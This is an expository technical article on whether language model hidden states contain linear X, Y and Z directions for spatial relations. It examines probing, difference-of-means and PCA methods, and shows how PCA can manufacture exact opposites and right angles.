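# Finding X, Y and Z directions for spatial relations in language model embeddings

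## What it would mean for a language model to have spatial axes

Spatial axes in a language model would be directions in the model's internal vector space that represent left–right, above–below and front–behind, much as X, Y and Z do in a coordinate system. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim to have found such directions, in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to small open models, chiefly Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and examined the geometry of the models' internal vectors. Their claim is easy to overread because "the model has an X axis" combines several statements about vectors, some of which could be true while others are false.

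### Hidden states and directions

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer. The integers carry no meaning. As Svozil (2026) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, token 7193 is no closer in sense to token 7194 than to token 20. The model uses each integer to look up a learned vector in a table with one vector per token, so "left" starts with the same vector in "she left the room" and "to the left of the cup". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. After a few layers, the two occurrences of "left" can have quite different vectors.

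A hidden state is a model's vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 3,072 numbers. Papers on the subject often call hidden states "embeddings", so they can be confused with static word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

A relation like "above" may not correspond to any simple pattern in the 3,072 numbers of an embedding. The idea that it might comes from static embeddings, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", suggesting that one vector represents gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this to the claim that networks represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025.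 They also list features that don't fit the hypothesis. For instance, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that days of the week lie on a circle.

A toy model whose hidden states have two numbers shows how a direction can represent a property. Suppose the hidden states average (5, 1) for sentences with "above" and (5, −1) for sentences with "below". The first number reflects what the sentences have in common, perhaps that they all describe furniture, and the second reflects how they differ. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so the dot product of the direction u = (0, 1) with the "above" average is 0×5 + 1×1 = 1, and with the "below" average it is −1. Because u has length 1, the dot product is the projection of the hidden state onto u, which measures how far the hidden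 state lies along u and, by its sign, on which side of zero.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For the two averages above it is 24/26, or 0.92, so they point almost the same way. Subtracting their midpoint (5, 0) from each gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Whether two relations are "opposite" therefore depends on the baseline, so Svozil includes the baseline in his definition of a coordinate along a direction. The angle also depends on the choice of inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The dot product is one of many.

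### Decodable, low-dimensional, aligned

The claim that a model "represents space" may mean that spatial information can be decoded from its hidden states, that this information lies in a low-dimensional subspace, or that the subspace has particular named axes. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next.

The weakest requirement is that spatial information can be decoded from the model's hidden states. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted to hidden states to predict some property. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used such probes to recover relative positions, orientations and absolute coordinates, with the best results in the intermediate layers and much worse results towards the end of the network. This shows that the information can be decoded linearly, but it is little evidence of how the information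 is arranged. Six relation words could be at six unrelated points in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a linear probe would still tell them apart.

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen vectors. One vector gives a line, two give a plane, and three give a three-dimensional space. The vectors for six unrelated categories generally need five dimensions once their average is subtracted. If the vectors for the six relation words fit into three, the words share structure that six arbitrary labels would lack, and the natural guess is that they form three pairs of opposites.

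But finding a three-dimensional subspace does not determine which directions in it are X, Y and Z. In a plane, for example, a cup two steps to the right and one step up has coordinates (2, 1). If both axes are turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, its coordinates become (2.12, −0.71). The distances between objects stay the same, and a linear probe can still recover the old coordinates exactly. Subtracting the second new coordinate from the first and dividing by √2 gives the original 2. Neither the plane itself nor successful decoding is therefore a reason to choose left–right and above–below as the axes over the two diagonals. That choice needs some further basis, such as the vectors for the actual spatial words lying along those axes.

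Axes also don't need to be perpendicular. A basis is a set of independent vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space. The vectors b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1) form a basis for the plane, although they meet at 45 degrees. In this basis, the cup at (2, 1) is b₁ + b₂. We can recover the amounts of b₁ and b₂ by taking the dot products of the cup's position with p₁ = (1, −1) and p₂ = (0, 1), respectively. Both equal 1. Each dot product depends on only one of the amounts, because p₁ is perpendicular to b₂ and p₂ is perpendicular to b₁.

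Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the same situation with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. They distinguish representation vectors, which write a feature into the hidden state, from probe vectors, which read it out. A feature's probe only has to be roughly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. In their toy example, the two representation vectors are 45 degrees apart and the two probes are 135 degrees apart. A reported angle between "the left axis" and "the above axis" therefore depends on whether the researchers measured representation vectors or probes.

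*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an axis that recurs across independently trained systems from an axis that lines up with a nameable feature. A spatial axis has to line up with a nameable feature, but it need not coincide with any single one of the hidden state's 3,072 entries. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why we shouldn't expect it to, since one can apply an arbitrary full-rank linear transformation to the hidden states, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the identical function with different coordinates. Training does leave some trace in the individual entries, which de Varda and colleagues call "partially canonical", but a "left" direction may well involve all 3,072 of them.

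One small network provides an example of decodable positions, a spatial subspace and axes in the same model. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on random walks over 4×4 grids. The text contained no coordinates, only arbitrary two-letter names for the squares with NORTH, SOUTH, EAST or WEST between them. Linear probes still recovered each square's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8 (1 would be perfect). In a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, the top two components lined up with the grid's x and y by layer 7.

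That last finding is surprising because a perfectly square grid has the same spread in every direction of its plane, so PCA would return an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes. If the alignment is not luck, the network's map must differ slightly from an exact copy of the grid, for instance by being stretched along one side.

### The definition of a spatial world model

Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model as a triple ⟨ℝ³, O, S⟩, where ℝ³ is three-dimensional space, O is a set of objects, and S is a state that gives each object's position relative to an origin. In their example, a cat is at the origin, a bag is at (1.0, 2.0, 0.5), and a car has its own coordinates.

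The basis property assigns a vector in the space to each of "left", "above" and "in front". The three vectors are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, and opposites are negations: the vector for "right" is minus the vector for "left", and "below" is minus "above". The composition property makes compound relations into sums, so that

r(above-left) ≈ r(above) + r(left),

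and more generally any relation is a weighted sum of the three basis vectors.

Any three-dimensional space has infinitely many bases. Tehenan and colleagues add that one of them matches ordinary words and that the match survives inside the model. They present the existence of such a basis as following from the definition, but these two additions do not. Left and up are at right angles in a room, but whether the corresponding directions in the model's 3,072-dimensional space are too is an open empirical question. The right angle is also the most dispensable part of the definition. If the axes were slanted to 45 degrees, every position would still be recoverable, opposites would still be exact negations, and compounds would still be exact sums. Right angles make the readout simpler, because a dot product with one direction picks up nothing of a direction perpendicular to it. Svozil warns against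 inferring more, since perpendicular directions can belong to concepts that are neither logically nor statistically independent.

### What six relation words can and cannot fix

The test sentences contain far less information than the definition. They follow the template "The ⟨object 1⟩ is ⟨relation⟩ the ⟨object 2⟩", filled in from 61 household nouns and six relation phrases: "above", "below", "to the left of", "to the right of", "in front of" and "behind". These phrases give the order of objects but not the distance between them. From "the lamp is above the cup" and "the cup is above the table", a reader can rank the three objects by height but cannot tell how far apart they are. Tehenan and colleagues label their sentences with coordinates but explicitly set distances aside, so any axis they find represents order and opposition, with no known unit of length.

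Each spatial word also covers a range of directions. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier psychological work in giving each relation a region of acceptability, which it sets at 180 degrees centered on the exact direction. An object halfway between straight ahead and straight left therefore falls inside both "in front" and "left", and a single vector for "left" is at best the middle of a broad region.

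The meaning of "left" also depends on the viewpoint, which linguists call a frame of reference. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south, an intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front and sides, and a relative frame uses a viewer's. Lee, Zhang and colleagues illustrate a scene in which the same ball is behind a car for the camera, to the left of the car for a woman standing in the scene, and to the right of the car from the car's own viewpoint. The benchmark *FoREST* (2025) removes the ambiguity by adding "from my perspective" or "from the car's perspective" to its sentences. Tehenan and colleagues' template has no such phrase.

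For an object without a front, such as a ball, even the viewer's position does not settle what "front" or "left" means, because languages differ in how they apply the viewer's axes to the object. English reverses front and back, so the "front" of the ball is the side facing the speaker. Hausa keeps the speaker's axes unchanged, which puts the front on the far side, and Tamil rotates them by 180 degrees, so left and right swap too. The vertical axis has little of this ambiguity, since gravity fixes it in ordinary upright scenes. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), which pairs captions with natural images, most of the captions whose meaning depends on the frame of reference involve left or right. Among 198 true left/right statements that involved a person, 78% used the relative frame and 16% the intrinsic one.

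Tehenan and colleagues' nouns include objects with a clear front and objects without one. A vase has no front, while chair, sofa, bed, bench and laptop are among the ten objects that Lee, Zhang and colleagues chose because they have a clear one. "The cup is to the left of the chair" therefore has at least two readings, which place the cup on different sides. A model could have flawless left–right geometry for these sentences without favoring either reading.

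### Four tests

The definition gives a checklist for judging any candidate axis, meaning any direction proposed to encode one spatial dimension in the model.

1. Opposition: measured from a common baseline, the vectors for "above" and "below" should have a cosine of −1, and likewise "left" and "right", "in front" and "behind".
2. Right angles: vectors from different dimensions, such as "left" and "above", should have a cosine of 0.
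3. Addition: the vector for a compound such as "above and to the left" should point the same way as the sum of the vectors for its parts.
4. Causal use: adding the vector for "left" to the hidden states while the model runs, an intervention known as steering, should turn its answer to "left".

The test for right angles is easy to pass, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Svozil gives the typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed one as about 1/√d for d dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions that is 0.018, or an angle of 89 degrees. We would therefore expect a cosine near 0 between "left" and "above" even if the two vectors were unrelated. A cosine near −1 almost never happens by chance, though it can have causes other than a model of space.

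Causal use differs from the other three criteria, which concern only where vectors lie. In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and insist that a probe can only provide evidence of formation. Baumgartner and colleagues give an example of one changing without the other. They fine-tuned a network on random walks after training it to find shortest paths, and its hidden states took on a noisy grid-like structure. But when they zeroed out the hidden states of the direction words at successive layers, the network still depended on those states at every layer, as did the original shortest-path network, which had no grid. A network trained only on random walks no longer needed them from layer 8 on.

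Lee and colleagues also want every such claim limited to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, because linear structure regularly appears in one combination of these and not in another. By that standard, the main results of Tehenan and colleagues apply only to layers 8, 16 and 24 of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, on sentences about household objects.

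## How candidate axes are extracted from hidden states

Researchers can compute a candidate axis from a model's hidden states in several ways, which can give different vectors even for the same sentences. Some of these methods make opposites point in opposite directions by construction, so the test for opposition cannot fail.

### Lines between antonyms

The basic idea is older than large language models. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, worked with GloVe, a set of static word embeddings with 300 numbers per word, learned from 42 billion tokens of web text. To get an axis for size, they subtracted the vector for one word from the vector for its antonym:

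size = large − small

The dot product of "horse" with this vector estimates how big horses are. Because a single pair of antonyms may be a poor guide, they used three words for each end, {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}, and averaged the differences across all nine pairs. They compared the projections with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size. The median correlation was 0.47, and correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender.

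The nine lines for one feature agreed only loosely, with an average cosine of 0.533 between each line and the mean of the other eight. The choice of words therefore affects the axis a lot, and "left" and "right" have few synonyms to average over.

Grand and colleagues also tested whether one end of the scale was enough to define the axis. The median correlation fell to 0.18 when they projected onto only the "more" end of each scale, and to 0 with only the "less" end. Either end would be enough if antonyms lay on opposite sides of the origin, but they evidently have a lot in common in these embeddings, and subtracting one end from the other removes it.

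Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, used many antonym lines at once as a new coordinate system. They stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix M and looked for coordinates e that rebuild a word's vector v as a weighted sum of the lines, so that

Mᵀe = v, which gives e = (Mᵀ)⁺v,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. If the lines aren't perpendicular, this gives different numbers from a dot product with each line. Take the cup at (2, 1) and the slanted basis (1, 0) and (1, 1) from earlier. The dot products are 2 and 3, whereas the pseudoinverse gives 1 and 1, the amounts that actually add up to (2, 1).

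Mathew and colleagues warn that the method becomes unstable when the number of antonym pairs is close to the number of dimensions. They had 1,468 pairs for 300 dimensions and tried several ways of choosing a smaller set. One repeatedly adds the pair whose line is closest to perpendicular to the lines already chosen. Right angles between axes chosen this way result from the selection, so we can learn little about the embeddings from them.

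### One template and six relations

Tehenan and colleagues took their vectors from whole sentences rather than from static embeddings. They built the sentences by combining pairs of nouns from a list of 61 ("lamp" appears twice) with each of the six relation phrases. They trained the probes on 90% of the nouns and tested them on the other 10%, so the probes had to handle new objects but not new relation phrases.

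From each sentence they took the hidden state of the last token before the full stop, which is "table" in "The cup is above the table." This hidden state can reflect the relation, unlike that of "cup", which comes before "above". If the object's name had several tokens, they averaged the hidden states of those tokens.

They then trained a linear probe for each relation at each layer. The probe for relation i has a weight vector wᵢ and gives a hidden state h the score

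scoreᵢ(h) = wᵢ · h.

A high score means the sentence probably contains relation i. Tehenan and colleagues used wᵢ as the candidate axis for that relation. This method assumes that the direction that best separates "above" from the other relations also represents "above".

The linear probes had an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24. (The methods section lists layer 12 in place of 16.) Small neural networks trained on the same task scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97, so they did not improve on the linear probes. However, each relation in this dataset has its own phrase, so a program that only searched the sentence for strings such as "above" would also score 1.00. A probe can reach that accuracy as long as the hidden state of "table" retains which of six phrases came before it.

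A classifier given only the wording can rival one given hidden states, even when the text is less uniform. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used a classifier to identify the spatial relation in image captions. It was right 63% of the time when given the caption's words without their order, but only 24% of the time when given the hidden states of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Chance was 6%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which probes whether a model will obey its developer's instructions or its user's, argues that a probe should be compared with a classifier trained on surface features of the prompt. In that paper, this baseline came within 17 points of the best probe. On Tehenan and colleagues' sentences, it would equal the probe.

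Tehenan and colleagues repeated the procedure on two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with 100,000 sentences each. They used only "above", "below", "left" and "right", so their evidence on "in front" and "behind" comes from a single model. Sixty nouns and four relations allow only 14,160 different sentences with two distinct objects, so most of the 100,000 must be repeats unless the larger set included nouns that aren't on the list.

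### When a probe and a difference of means disagree

A simpler recipe requires no training. Average the hidden states of all "above" sentences, do the same for "below", and subtract:

d = μ_above − μ_below

Tehenan and colleagues used probe weights to test whether opposite relations have opposite directions, and class means to test whether compound relations are sums of simpler ones. They justify using both methods by stating that the probe weight wᵢ is approximately proportional to μᵢ − μ_rest, where μᵢ is the mean for relation i and μ_rest is the mean for all the other relations. A small example shows that this can be far from true.

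Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The relation contributes (0, 1) for "above" and (0, −1) for "below". The size of the second object also makes a contribution, (2, 2) if it is large and (−2, −2) if it is small. The hidden state is the sum of the two contributions:

| Relation | Second object | Hidden state | Projection onto (0, 1) | Dot product with (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | large | (2, 3) | 3 | 1 |
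| above | small | (−2, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| below | large | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| below | small | (−2, −3) | −3 | −1 |

If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their difference points along (0, 1), exactly the direction in which the relation moves the hidden state. But this direction classifies the relation poorly, because object size affects the value along it more than the relation does. "Below" with a large object gets a higher value than "above" with a small one.

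A least-squares probe instead gives w = (−1, 1), which predicts every label without error. This vector is perpendicular to the size contribution, so size does not affect its predictions. It is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. In the terms of Garg and colleagues, the difference of means is the representation vector and w is the probe vector.

Now suppose the two features are correlated, so that three quarters of the "above" sentences have a large second object and three quarters of the "below" sentences have a small one. The means move to (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Their difference now includes some of the effect of size, so it is 27 degrees away from the relation's own direction. The probe is still (−1, 1), and the angle between it and the difference of means has grown to 72 degrees. The correlation doesn't affect the probe in this noiseless example, but with noisier hidden states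 the probe would also use size as evidence for the relation.

The general formula is in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026). If the hidden states in both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they spread in each direction, the classifier's direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_above − μ_below).

Logistic regression gives the same direction if the two classes are also balanced and Gaussian. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions where the hidden states vary a lot and more to those where they vary little. The claim that wᵢ is proportional to a difference of means therefore holds if the spread is the same in every direction, and otherwise only in special cases.

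In real models the discrepancy can be large. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports an average absolute cosine of 0.069 between the two kinds of direction (an angle of about 86 degrees), even though both kinds separated the classes cleanly. Tehenan and colleagues don't report the corresponding angle for their spatial relations in the full space.

Results from two papers favor the difference of class means over classifier weights for learning how a hidden state changes when "below" becomes "above". *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed the difference of means as an alternative to logistic regression for finding directions that separate true from false statements. The method was about as accurate as a classifier, and its directions had more influence on the model's output. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reached a similar conclusion using simulated two-dimensional data, and also reports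 that classifier weights are sensitive to the random seed and the strength of regularization (the penalty on large weights).

The quality of a difference of means depends on how balanced the data are. Tehenan and colleagues' data are well balanced because every pair of nouns occurs with every relation. Whatever the nouns contribute is therefore the same in each class mean and cancels in the subtraction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about paired data in general.

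Taking a difference of means does not cancel differences between the phrases themselves. "Above" and "below" are one word each, and "to the left of" and "to the right of" are four words each, but "in front of" is three words and "behind" is one. The front–behind axis could therefore include an effect of sentence length that the other two axes lack.

### Regression to coordinates

If each example comes with numerical coordinates, one can fit all the axes at once. Put the n hidden states in the rows of a matrix H and their x, y and z coordinates in the rows of Y, and solve

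Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − HW‖².

The three columns of Ŵ are the candidate axes. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* used probes of this kind on text-only models and found more decodable spatial information in instruction-tuned models than in the base models.

Tehenan and colleagues give this formula and label their sentences with coordinates, but the only probe results they report are classification accuracies. Machine-written summaries of the paper online quote regression figures that are not in it. Such figures would add little for these sentences. A sentence with one relation has only six possible targets if distances are ignored, such as (0, 0, 1) for "above", so predicting the coordinates amounts to identifying the relation.

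Regression also cannot test whether a model represents "above" and "below" as opposites. It gives one vector per dimension, so the vector for "below" is minus the vector for "above" because the researcher coded them as −1 and +1. Taking the difference between the means of two opposites has the same problem. The test requires a separate vector for each relation, such as the wᵢ described earlier or the difference between each class mean and the mean of all sentences.

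A further problem concerns directions in which the hidden states barely vary. If we rotate the hidden states so that their entries are uncorrelated, the least-squares weight on entry j is

wⱼ = cov(hⱼ, y) / var(hⱼ).

Suppose one entry has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the coordinate y, so its weight is 1. A second entry has a variance of 0.0001 and, perhaps by accident, a covariance of 0.001 with y, so its weight is 10. The second entry dominates the direction of w, even though it accounts for only a hundredth as much of the variation in y as the first.

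*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) identifies this as a systematic fault of least-squares probes without regularization. It suggests checking whether the covariance reappears in a fresh sample of prompts, and whether changing the hidden state along the direction changes the model's output as it should. Tehenan and colleagues regularized their probes only by early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling. Early stopping usually limits the growth of such weights, but it is unclear how much it did so here.

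### Swapped questions

Vision-language models receive an image as well as text, in the form of vectors that encode patches of the image. This allows researchers to ask about a relation that the text doesn't state. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, showed a model an image and asked "Is A to the left or right of B?" and then, about the same image, "Is B to the left or right of A?" The correct answer changes from one to the other. They took the hidden state of the final token at an intermediate layer for both questions and subtracted:

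δ = h(second question) − h(first question)

The two members of a pair share the same image and the same words in a different order, so subtracting their hidden states should cancel most of what is irrelevant to the relation. In the toy example, pairing works even when size and relation are correlated. Both (2, 3) − (2, 1) and (−2, −1) − (−2, −3) equal (0, 2), so an average over pairs gives the relation's direction regardless of how many pairs have large objects. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the same ideal case, in which the differences vary only along the direction in which the feature moves the hidden state.

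In a swapped pair, the object that the question mentions first and the answer both change along with the relation. The effect of mention order should average out over many images with different objects. Averaging cannot separate the answer from the relation, because at the final token the model is about to produce "left" or "right", and that choice flips whenever the relation does. A left–right axis obtained from δ might therefore largely represent the model's next word.

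*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) provides some evidence that the final token's hidden state holds more than the answer. The researchers trained a four-way probe on final-token hidden states from questions that seven models had answered correctly. On questions that the models got wrong after another spatial option was added to the choices, the probe still recovered the true relation with 0.998 accuracy. When a blank image replaced the real one, accuracy fell to 0.137, below chance, so the probe was not getting the relation from the prompt text. This shows that the true relation is present apart from the chosen answer, but not how much each contributes to δ.

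Min and colleagues sort their pairs into left, right, above, below, far and close, and reverse the sign of one category in each opposing pair before pooling them. The same image counts as "left" if the question names A first and as "right" if it names B first, and switching between the two questions turns δ into −δ. If the dataset chose the order at random, the average vectors for "left" and "right" would therefore be exact negatives except for sampling noise.

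### Averaging over a grid of positions

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked the same question about every image of a given pair of objects, "Is the x to the left or right of the y?", and varied where the objects were. They pasted pictures of 55 three-dimensional object models, two at a time, onto random natural backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a 4×4 grid. The 90 pairs of objects, four object sizes and 16 × 15 ways to place two objects in different cells gave 86,400 images.

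For each image, they took the hidden state of the object's name, such as "thermometer", in the question about the image. If the name has several tokens, they used the last one. They chose object names because replacing the hidden states of those words in the middle layers with ones from a mirrored image changed the model's answer. Let φ(o, i, j) be the hidden state of object o's name when the object is in cell (i, j). The procedure has four steps.

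1. Average over the 16 cells to get the object's mean, φ̄(o).
2. Subtract it: Δ(o, i, j) = φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o).
3. Average Δ(o, i, j) over all objects. The result, Δ(i, j), is the "spatial ID" of the cell.
4. For every two cells in the same row, subtract the spatial ID of the left cell from that of the right cell. The average of these 24 differences is the horizontal vector. The vertical vector comes from the columns in the same way.

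Step 2 removes the object's contribution exactly if a hidden state is the sum of a part that depends only on the object and a part that depends only on the cell. If a model encodes the position of a cup differently from the position of a dog, step 3 averages those differences away, and the spatial ID contains only what the objects have in common. The last step gives the outer columns three times the weight of the inner ones and returns a single vector even if the four columns lie on a curve.

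Kang and colleagues found that the spatial IDs of 11 vision-language models formed an approximate grid in the layers where image information reaches the text, though in some models the horizontal and vertical vectors were highly correlated. Changing the object sizes, the number of object pairs or the question made little difference. The grid appeared even with the question "Is there an x or y in the image?", which doesn't mention location, so it is not a by-product of asking about left and right. In their checks with different numbers of objects, the two axes explained roughly half or more of the variance in the spatial IDs, so a good deal of the structure may be neither horizontal nor vertical.

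The grid also doesn't separate an object's position in the image from its relation to the other object. When an object is in the leftmost column, 12 of the 15 cells available to the other object are to its right. So a spatial ID for the left side of the image may partly encode being to the left of the other object. Because the grid is flat, it provides horizontal and vertical vectors but none for depth.

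Kang and colleagues propose that these vectors come from positional encodings, the sets of numbers that vision-language models attach to image patches to indicate where each patch is. If attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, copies the contents of an object's patch into the object's name, it also copies part of the positional encoding. In three models, a linear fit from three components of the positional encoding explained 85 to 90% of the variance in the spatial IDs, measured on the same positions used to make the fit. With two components, it explained only 46 to 61%. They suggest that the third component represents distance from the center of the image.

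A text-only model has no image patches to copy from. The axes that Kang and colleagues extracted are therefore weak evidence that similar axes exist in the Llama model that Tehenan and colleagues studied, even if both sets look like a coordinate system.

Directions estimated from artificial grids seem to be useful elsewhere. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) used scenes with two or three objects at fixed grid positions to estimate a direction for each of left, right, above and below in three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The directions transferred to benchmarks of natural images without retraining.

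### Principal components of a handful of vectors

Several of these studies run PCA on the extracted vectors as a last step. Tehenan and colleagues scale the probe vectors to length 1, stack them and subtract their average. They keep the top three components for six relations and the top two for four relations, and describe each probe vector by its dot products with those components.

Subtracting the average is reasonable. If the relation with the highest score wins, adding the same vector to all six wᵢ changes no prediction, so their common part doesn't help identify which relation a sentence contains. But after the subtraction, the six vectors can vary in at most five dimensions, however many numbers each of them has. Tehenan and colleagues report that the top three components explain nearly 100% of the variance in the probe directions. For six mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length,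 the top three would explain only 60%, so the probe vectors do have some shared structure.

The three directions PCA finds may not be X, Y and Z. The vectors for "to the left of" and "to the right of" may share a component because the phrases are so similar, and each of the other two pairs may share a component of its own. If so, two of the five dimensions left after centering distinguish the three pairs from each other, and the other three distinguish the two members of each pair. Only those three are candidates for X, Y and Z. PCA keeps the three dimensions with the most variance, and if the shared components are large, these will include the dimensions that distinguish left–right sentences from above–below sentences.

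## Testing for opposites and right angles

Tehenan and colleagues compared the probe vectors for opposite relations in the raw space of the full hidden states, and again after projecting them onto the top principal components. After the projection, the vectors for opposite relations point in almost exactly opposite directions, but in raw space only those for left and right come close to doing so.

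### Angles before and after PCA

The table shows the cosines at layer 24 of the three-billion-parameter Llama model and at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, which was tested on only two pairs.

| Model and layer | Opposites | Raw cosine | Raw angle | Cosine after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | above/below | −0.45 | 117° | −0.98 to −0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | left/right | −0.96 | 164° | −0.98 to −0.997 |
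| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | front/behind | −0.11 | 96° | −0.98 to −0.997 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | the two pairs | −0.20 and −0.17 | 102° and 100° | −0.9999 and −0.98 |

Tehenan and colleagues print all of these values as positive numbers and don't state their sign convention. They write that the weight vector for "below" is approximately minus the weight vector for "above", and a value near 1 supports this only if it is the cosine between one vector and the negative of the other. The table above reverses the sign to give the ordinary cosine between the two vectors. If the printed 0.96 were an ordinary cosine, the vectors for "left" and "right" would point almost the same way.

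The printed angles also need checking. For left/right at layer 16, one of their tables gives a cosine of 0.3433 and an angle of 62.92 degrees, but that cosine corresponds to 69.9 degrees.

In raw space, the evidence for opposition is strong for left/right, moderate for above/below and weak for front/behind. The Qwen3 vectors are much closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

We can also use the raw cosine to calculate how much of each vector lies along the candidate axis. Each vector in a pair equals the pair's midpoint plus or minus half the difference between the two vectors. The difference is the candidate axis, and the midpoint is what the two vectors share. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is −a, the axis accounts for a fraction (1 + a)/2 of each vector's squared length. That is 98% for left/right at layer 24, about 73% for above/below and 56% for front/behind. It would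 be 50% for two perpendicular vectors, which aren't opposed at all.

### How PCA creates exact opposites

The improvement after PCA follows almost entirely from how PCA works. Tehenan and colleagues don't give the following derivation, but it uses only the steps they describe: scaling the probe vectors to length 1, subtracting their average and keeping the top components.

Take the case of four relations. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit vectors for "above" and "below", and v₁ and v₂ those for "left" and "right". Suppose that the opposites are at least slightly opposed and that vectors from different pairs are perpendicular:

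u₁ · u₂ = −a, v₁ · v₂ = −b, with a and b above 0, and all other dot products equal to 0.

Three combinations of these vectors describe everything that remains after centering:

- D_u = u₁ − u₂, the difference between "above" and "below"
- D_v = v₁ − v₂, the difference between "left" and "right"
- T = (u₁ + u₂) − (v₁ + v₂), which separates the vertical pair from the horizontal pair

They are perpendicular to one another. Subtracting the average of the four vectors gives

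- above: ½D_u + ¼T
- below: −½D_u + ¼T
- left: ½D_v − ¼T
- right: −½D_v − ¼T

PCA ranks the three directions by how much the four vectors vary along them. The sums of squares are 1 + a along D_u, 1 + b along D_v and 1 − (a + b)/2 along T. Since a and b are positive, the first two sums are above 1 and the third is below 1. The top two components are therefore the difference vectors D_u and D_v, and the projection removes T.

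This leaves "above" at ½D_u and "below" at −½D_u, with a cosine of exactly −1. The same happens to "left" and "right", and the two axes are exactly perpendicular. This holds for any positive a and b, so raw cosines of −0.01 would produce the same angles as raw cosines of −0.99.

The raw vectors from different pairs don't have to be perpendicular either. If the cosines between them all equal c, only the variation along T changes, to 1 − (a + b)/2 − 2c. PCA still removes T as long as that variation is the smallest of the three values. For example, the raw vectors for "above" and "left" could be 73 degrees apart (c = 0.3) but 90 degrees apart in the plot. Right angles between the axes after PCA are therefore not evidence of right angles in the hidden-state space.

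For Qwen3 at layer 20, a and b are 0.20 and 0.17. If the cosines between pairs are about zero, the sums of squares are 1.20, 1.17 and 0.815. The plane of the top two components then leaves out 26% of the variation, which is the part that the opposites have in common.

Six relations behave in the same way. With perpendicular pairs, the top three components are the three difference vectors, and all three pairs of opposites become antipodal. This explains how left/right, with a raw cosine of −0.96, and front/behind, with −0.11, can both end up at −0.98 or lower. The result isn't exactly −1 because the cosines between pairs aren't exactly equal, so the distance from −1 after PCA reflects how uneven those cosines are and is a poor measure of how strongly the opposites are opposed.

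### What the projection still shows

PCA receives no information about which relations are opposites, so the correct pairing comes from the vectors themselves. If the vector for "above" were more opposed to "left" than to "below", the projection would put "above" and "left" at opposite ends. The picture shows that each relation is more negatively related to its opposite than to the other relations.

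However, a model could pass this test even if only slightly more of its "above" and "below" vectors lay along a common line than expected by chance. In 3,072 dimensions, unrelated vectors have cosines of around ±0.02. If each pair of opposites had a cosine of −0.1 and everything else were random, PCA would normally find the right pairs and give them cosines below −0.98.

The top three components reportedly explain nearly 100% of the variance, but this is not separate evidence if they were computed from only four vectors. After centering, four vectors span at most three dimensions, so three components explain all of the variance even if the vectors are random.

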